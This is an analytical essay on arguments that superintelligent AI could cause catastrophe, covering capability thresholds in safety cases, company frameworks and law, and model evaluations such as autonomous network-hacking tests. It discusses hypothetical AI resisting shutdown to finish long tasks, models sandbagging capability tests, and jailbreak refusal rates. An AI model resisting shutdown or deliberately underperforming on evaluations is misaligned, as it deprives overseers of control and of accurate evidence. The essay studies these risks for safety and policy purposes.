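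Häggström accepts that his reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three are true, people might not be safe. He cites Bostrom's example of a machine that discovers that maximising pleasure is the only moral aim, and replaces us with matter arranged to feel more of it.

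### Can one sense support the whole argument?

Defining intelligence as general competence at achieving goals seems to be enough for the argument. This competence includes skill at moral reasoning, because a machine that understands what people consider wrong can predict and influence them better. But having this skill is different from wanting to be good, since a con artist may understand trust better than his victims do and use that understanding to cheat them.

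Müller and Cannon's comparison with an army supports this reading. A general who gives up a battle in order to win the war has widened the frame a great deal without changing the final goal. Thinking more broadly about means does not in itself give an agent a new way to judge its ends.

The reply is less convincing about the kind of machine that people will build. Häggström assumes that his paperclip machine has a single, stable final goal, and he admits that his reasoning here is slightly circular. We have many vague and conflicting goals, which may be why reflection changes us. He attributes this to human confusion, but an AI trained on human writing could be confused in the same way. Reflection might then change its goals for better or worse, so its developers could not count on good goals lasting.

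Someone could still define intelligence to include moral insight and acting on it. A functional definition, for example, might list this among the roles that a mind's states have to play. A superintelligence would then be good by definition, but the first premise would lose most of its support, because benchmarks and time horizons don't measure goodness. A machine that lacked only goodness would not count as superintelligent, but it could still do everything that worries people about superintelligence.

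The charge of equivocation therefore does not defeat the argument. However, the orthogonality thesis cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, because that likelihood depends on which goals AI systems get from their training.

### Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but questions what would happen next. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing, who invented the computer, from an average person, who invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, suggesting that many of Turing's contemporaries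 were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

Chalmers could avoid the confusion by writing only about design ability, as Thorstad acknowledges. The premise would then depend on just one skill, but improving that skill would not guarantee better strategy or persuasion.

Thorstad also expects progress to slow because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine tenths of a process can become as fast as we like but the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build.

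Bostrom's reasoning about growth fits in a short formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of research effort, adjusted for quality. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a machine does all the research itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, and suppose recalcitrance is proportional to I^a. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I^(1−a), and the result depends on a:

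- If a is 1, improvements become harder as fast as the machine becomes more intelligent, and intelligence grows at a steady pace.
- If a is 0, improvements stay equally hard and growth is exponential.
- If a is −1, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time.

Bostrom assumed that a was −1. In his version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Real growth can't continue like this for long. A 1960 model used the same kind of curve to forecast an infinite human population by 2026.

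Bostrom supported his assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and supposed that research effort had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad points out that the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

But this conclusion depends on how we measure intelligence. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors grew about three millionfold. If intelligence is proportional to that number, the effort per unit fell enormously even though the effort per doubling rose. The value of a is then about −0.8, which still leads to an explosion. If intelligence instead rises by one unit with each doubling of transistors, the effort per unit rose eighteenfold and no explosion follows.

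Thorstad prefers a scale of the second kind. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in chess and Go ratings. But by convention, a player 400 rating points ahead should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player 800 ahead about a hundred, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. As Gregory Lewis argues, no measure of AI capability has natural units, so neither side can show from these figures whether intelligence as such will explode. Thorstad is right to ask what "orders of magnitude more intelligent" means.

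A defender of the argument doesn't need to assume an explosion, because a machine somewhat better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, running in thousands of copies, could be dangerous enough. Thorstad replies that without a sudden leap, rivals and governments have more time to react, the machines have less power, and the danger is further away. His first two points still stand, but the third is weaker than it was in 2024, now that METR's estimate suggests AI has sped up progress at one leading company by a factor of about 1.7. However, this estimate, like the Turing example, covers one short period and doesn't show that the growth will last.

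### Drexler on learning, competence and small goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI might speed up AI research with no obvious limit, but that this did not require a machine that transforms itself. He also argued that the usual definitions of superintelligence fail to distinguish learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system and then release a fixed version.

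AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms and testing new systems. Drexler expected different AI services to do these tasks, just as other services translate texts or drive cars. Together, these services could do almost anything, including creating new services. People might choose to build a dangerous agent with them, but the services would not need one to do this work.

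He also used the orthogonality thesis against the instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a very small goal. A system whose only goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing by acquiring resources or surviving afterwards, however intelligent it is. "Almost any goal" in the fourth premise should therefore be "almost any goal whose success depends on the longer-term future".

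This corrects the argument, but how much safety it provides depends on what people build. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services") objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected, but that his abstract picture still fitted well. Many jobs that companies give to AI have limits, but the same model may do all of them, in which case its instructions keep it to one small task, rather than a lack of ability.

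The tasks are also getting longer, and public models can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. An AI halfway through a long job has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown until it finishes, even if it has no reason to survive afterwards. Drexler also recognised that people might give AI open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and thought this would raise particularly difficult problems.

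His distinction between learning and competence has also become less clear. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned the ARC-AGI-3 games while its parameters stayed fixed. A released model may therefore learn skills it lacked when its developers tested it.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether greater intelligence would lead to catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without escaping human control. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, the main disagreement is whether making a system more capable automatically makes it more powerful.

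Power here means how much a system can change in the world. An AI that could run a bank well has little power over banking if no bank uses it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore think self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence.

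They also doubt that AI can do far better than people at many important tasks. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing pushed forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that the best teams may already be close to the limit because much of the future is unpredictable.

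The argument has a gap between capability and power, since no definition of intelligence includes access to banks, laboratories or weapons. Thorstad argues that even deliberate use of all existing nuclear weapons would probably not wipe out humanity, so showing that an AI could cause a financial crash or launch a missile doesn't show that it could cause human extinction.

But a capable AI could gain power in ordinary ways, for example by breaking into computers, earning money or persuading people. People may also give it power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* suggests that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will weaken the barriers that slow AI's spread. *AI is not normal technology* adds that even if AI spreads slowly, it could change human life more than any earlier technology.

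Narayanan and Kapoor write that limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. These limits protect people only while someone maintains them. To judge how dangerous a system is, we therefore need to know what it can access and who can stop it, as well as how capable it is.

### Risks that don't depend on general intelligence

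Müller and Cannon think highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

The risk from misuse depends on very few of the original argument's premises. Suppose a criminal group has an AI that is excellent at breaking into the computers that control power grids and poor at everything else. The group supplies the goal, so it doesn't matter which goals an AI might develop by itself. The AI doesn't have to improve itself or resist shutdown. The group also supplies some of the power, such as money and stolen passwords. The AI only has to be very good at one task, and it could score very low on a test of general intelligence.

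Some systems may do harm even if nobody intends a crime. Drexler warned about services that please the people they harm, such as games that AI has made more addictive. He also warned that specialised services could interact in ways nobody designed. For example, an online casino might use one system to choose whom to advertise to, another to write the advertisements and a third to set the bonuses, each adjusted to increase revenue. Together they could become very good at finding people with gambling problems and keeping them playing, even though none of them represents addiction.

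Something like instrumental convergence could happen in such a group even if no part of it plans ahead. Services that make money attract investment and stay in use, so the group as a whole gains resources and persists. Drexler called these tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow towards light, and compared them with tendencies already present in the world economy. Switching off one system might not stop the process, because its owners would have reason to replace it.

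The table below shows how the original argument depends on the definition. General competence here includes latent ability, because a machine may be dangerous before anyone has seen all it can do.

| Premise or conclusion | Skill at one task | Learning ability | General competence | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will exceed human intelligence | Already true of many tasks, but too narrow | Not enough alone | The sense required | Not required |
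| They will build ever better machines | Enough to begin, if the task is AI research | Helps them learn from experiments | Required of the machines they build | Not required |
| Intelligence can go with almost any goal | True | True in principle | True in principle, but likelihood unknown | False if intelligence includes acting on moral insight |
| Almost any goal gives reason to seek resources and resist shutdown | False for short, limited tasks | Not enough alone | Plausible for long-term goals | Not required |
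| A superintelligence could cause a catastrophe | Misuse could cause one without superintelligence | Not enough alone | Only with enough power | Not required |

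## Capability thresholds in safety cases and law

Companies and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities before deciding what to allow. A company that wants to release a model may write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. The simplest safety case for an AI model is the *inability argument*: the model failed a test of a dangerous ability, so it lacks the ability, so releasing it is safe.

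A test shows only performance, but the argument needs a claim about latent ability, and some further assumptions too. Written out, its premises are:

1. The model failed the test.
2. A model with the ability would have passed.
3. Nobody will give the model the ability after its release.
4. A model without the ability can't cause the harm in question.

A pass on a capability test is easier to interpret than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into that network, but a model that fails may have lacked either the ability or the right conditions to use it.

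### Elicitation and the safety margin

A model that refuses to help with hacking hasn't "tried" in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and neither has one that deliberately does badly (*sandbagging*). A model may also try and fail because it has too little memory, time or software to work with. On ARC-AGI-3, a different harness (the software that connects a model to its task) raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points.

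Good elicitation removes as many of these obstacles as possible. Evaluators try many instructions, provide suitable tools and test versions of the model that don't refuse. Some also train the model briefly on similar tasks, because a skill that appears after so little training was either already there or easy for the model to learn.

A few evaluators with a few weeks will probably miss things that thousands of users discover over the following year. Evaluators can allow for this by adding a margin, treating a model as dangerous somewhat before it reaches the level that worries them. Suppose a regulator is worried about models that can complete 40-hour hacking projects, and expects users' discoveries to add as much as six months of ordinary progress. If the length of the projects models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 3.2 times in six months, so the regulator should act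 when a model reaches about 13 hours. The six-month figure is a guess about what users will discover later.

### The UK's cyber test of December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to break into. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on Zero Energy, the hardest of these networks so far. Its security is stronger than that of the network Claude Mythos Preview was the first to beat, in April, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

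GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, with an unrelated infrastructure problem stopping its twelfth.

The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are evidence of what the models can do, not of what OpenAI's customers can get them to do. The models had no human help, which a criminal group could provide. In other ways the test was easier than a real attack, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute put the model's median cost at $168 per run.

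GPT-5.6 Sol failed with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so its failure is better evidence of inability than a failure under harder conditions would be. But the number of attempts limits what we can infer. Suppose it had 12 attempts, as the newer models did. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 12 more than half the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). An attacker who could pay for 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. They may not be, because a model that overlooks a weakness once may overlook it every time. A real security team might also notice the early failures.

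GPT-6 Astra's record shows how an inability argument can go wrong. The security company Irregular had tested the model earlier, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A less careful reader could have taken the failures as proof that well-defended networks were safe from the model, and would then have been surprised by the institute's results. Those results don't strictly contradict Irregular's, since the targets were different and the setup error made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended.

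Irregular also found that Astra, the newer model, was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, scoring 52% against 51%. Zero Energy had no defenders to evade, so the institute's test did not measure this skill. The perfect record in that test is therefore weak evidence of how Astra would perform against a network with an alert security team.

Results also apply only to the version tested. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's easier company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the later version also beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

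Once a model has passed such a test, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the capability, and has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk. These safeguards all depend on OpenAI keeping control of the model.

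### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the material it never read

A company that publishes a model's *weights* (its parameters) gives up that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the company's monitoring and train it further.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the risk before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement. Much of the remaining improvement presumably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove because it was advertising the model as a rival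 to the best American ones at coding.

Moonshot removed some of the model's skill, which lowered its priors in Chollet's formula, but there is no reason to think it removed any learning ability. A user might recover the lost 9.5 points by retraining the model on the missing material, which would take far less computing power than Moonshot used to train it originally. Retraining might not even be necessary, since a model can also use material included in its prompt.

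The removal could still be worthwhile, because retraining takes data, equipment and some expertise, and many would-be criminals have none of these. But the test score doesn't measure how much protection the removal gives. To measure that, a tester would have to retrain the model on hacking material and record how much training restoring the score took. An inability argument for open weights has to cover everything users could plausibly turn the model into. It also has to hold for years, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

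### Training compute as a proxy

Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by regulating models according to the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers any "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

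A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of a model's total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Doubling the parameters puts the total well over it.

Leading companies rarely publish these totals, but their newest models are almost certainly above 10²⁵ and probably above 10²⁶. GPT-4, which most estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵, is also above the European threshold. It was among the most advanced models in 2023 but is now far behind them, so it exceeds the threshold without fitting the definition that the threshold is meant to approximate. The Act lets a company dispute the presumption, and lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself.

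Some capable models fall below both thresholds. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A successor trained with three times as much computation would still be below the European threshold.

There is still a good case for using compute. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, so the rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. A model also can't lower this measurement by deliberately underperforming, as it could on a capability test. Lawmakers don't have to agree on what intelligence is, and small companies and universities can be confident that they're exempt. Within one generation of methods, models trained with more compute also usually do better at most tasks.

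The case against using training computation as a threshold is that its relationship to capability keeps changing. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, although it was more capable. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵ about two years later. Training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses while it works, which can greatly raise its scores.

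Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models, but a poor way to decide which models are safe. SB 53 mostly uses it for the first purpose. Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that includes how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Covering a harmless model mainly adds paperwork, but if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, there may be no requirement for anyone to examine it.

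### Thresholds in company frameworks

Company frameworks list the dangerous abilities directly, usually including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

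This is a capacity definition of one narrow ability, regardless of how intelligent the model is otherwise or how much computation went into it. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, which rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below that level. A company that waited for proof that a model was Critical would be relying on an inability argument in the meantime.

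The UK institute says its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second description fairly well, since the models found their own way through a hardened network. They are weaker evidence for the first, because Zero Energy is one simulated network and not "many" real ones. A company that preferred a lower rating could argue over the meaning of "many" or "hardened", and in most cases it would be rating its own model.

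A list of abilities also doesn't cover harm from abilities left off it. For example, a system that is very good at keeping gamblers playing could do a lot of harm without coming near any of the usual thresholds.

### The "precursor" traits in the Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill tries to define superintelligence itself. It has not become law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

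*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Sanders bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would also have to stop until a new federal department had written rules for them.

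*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, has a looser definition. It covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra arguably matches people on a broad range of tasks already. Whether it outperforms them on *most* tasks depends on who chooses the tasks and which people it is compared with, as it did with OpenAI's charter. The phrase about modification is sensible because it accounts for cases like Kimi's, where a little retraining could restore what the developer left out. But "easily" is vague and could allow for anything from an afternoon's work to a million dollars' worth.

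Evaluators can't safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try, so they have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as tests of hacking and persuasion. An inability argument based on those tests would need an enormous safety margin.

The bill deals with this by also banning systems that show early signs of superintelligence. It calls such a sign a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which covers anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it names six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's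 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Reason argues that this would outlaw today's leading models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in their press release, that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI." The Zero Energy results support the hacking claim. The research claim depends on how much of the process a system has to automate. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI was doing 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A court could decide that 26% counts as automating research, or that a system must do all of the work.

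Deception is the broadest of these traits. If the bill's wording is as broad as Roll Call's summary, it covers GPT-4.5, which passed for human in the Turing test. It might even cover ELIZA, which few people would call a step towards superintelligence.

Here is how the different rules would apply to some of these systems:

| Rule | What triggers it | Would catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | GPT-4 and almost certainly today's leading models | Efficient models such as Kimi K2, unless the Commission designates them |
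| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Probably today's largest models | GPT-4, Kimi K2 |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Autonomous attacks on hardened targets | Both Astra models, on the institute's reading | GPT-5.6 Sol, and dangers that aren't on the company's list |
| Sanders–Casar traits | Any one of six abilities | Today's leading models, by the sponsors' account | Harmful systems with none of the six, such as an addictive game |

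The sponsors have a reasonable motive for making the ban so broad. If AI that can automate research could lead to superintelligence within months, a ban that applied only to superintelligence might come too late. The precursor traits are a safety margin, like the regulator's 13 hours in the example above, but "could lead to" doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A rough threshold is tolerable when crossing it leads to more testing, as in Europe and California, whereas the penalties in this bill go up to 20 years in prison. A developer facing that would need to know how much automation, and what sort of deception, the law covers.
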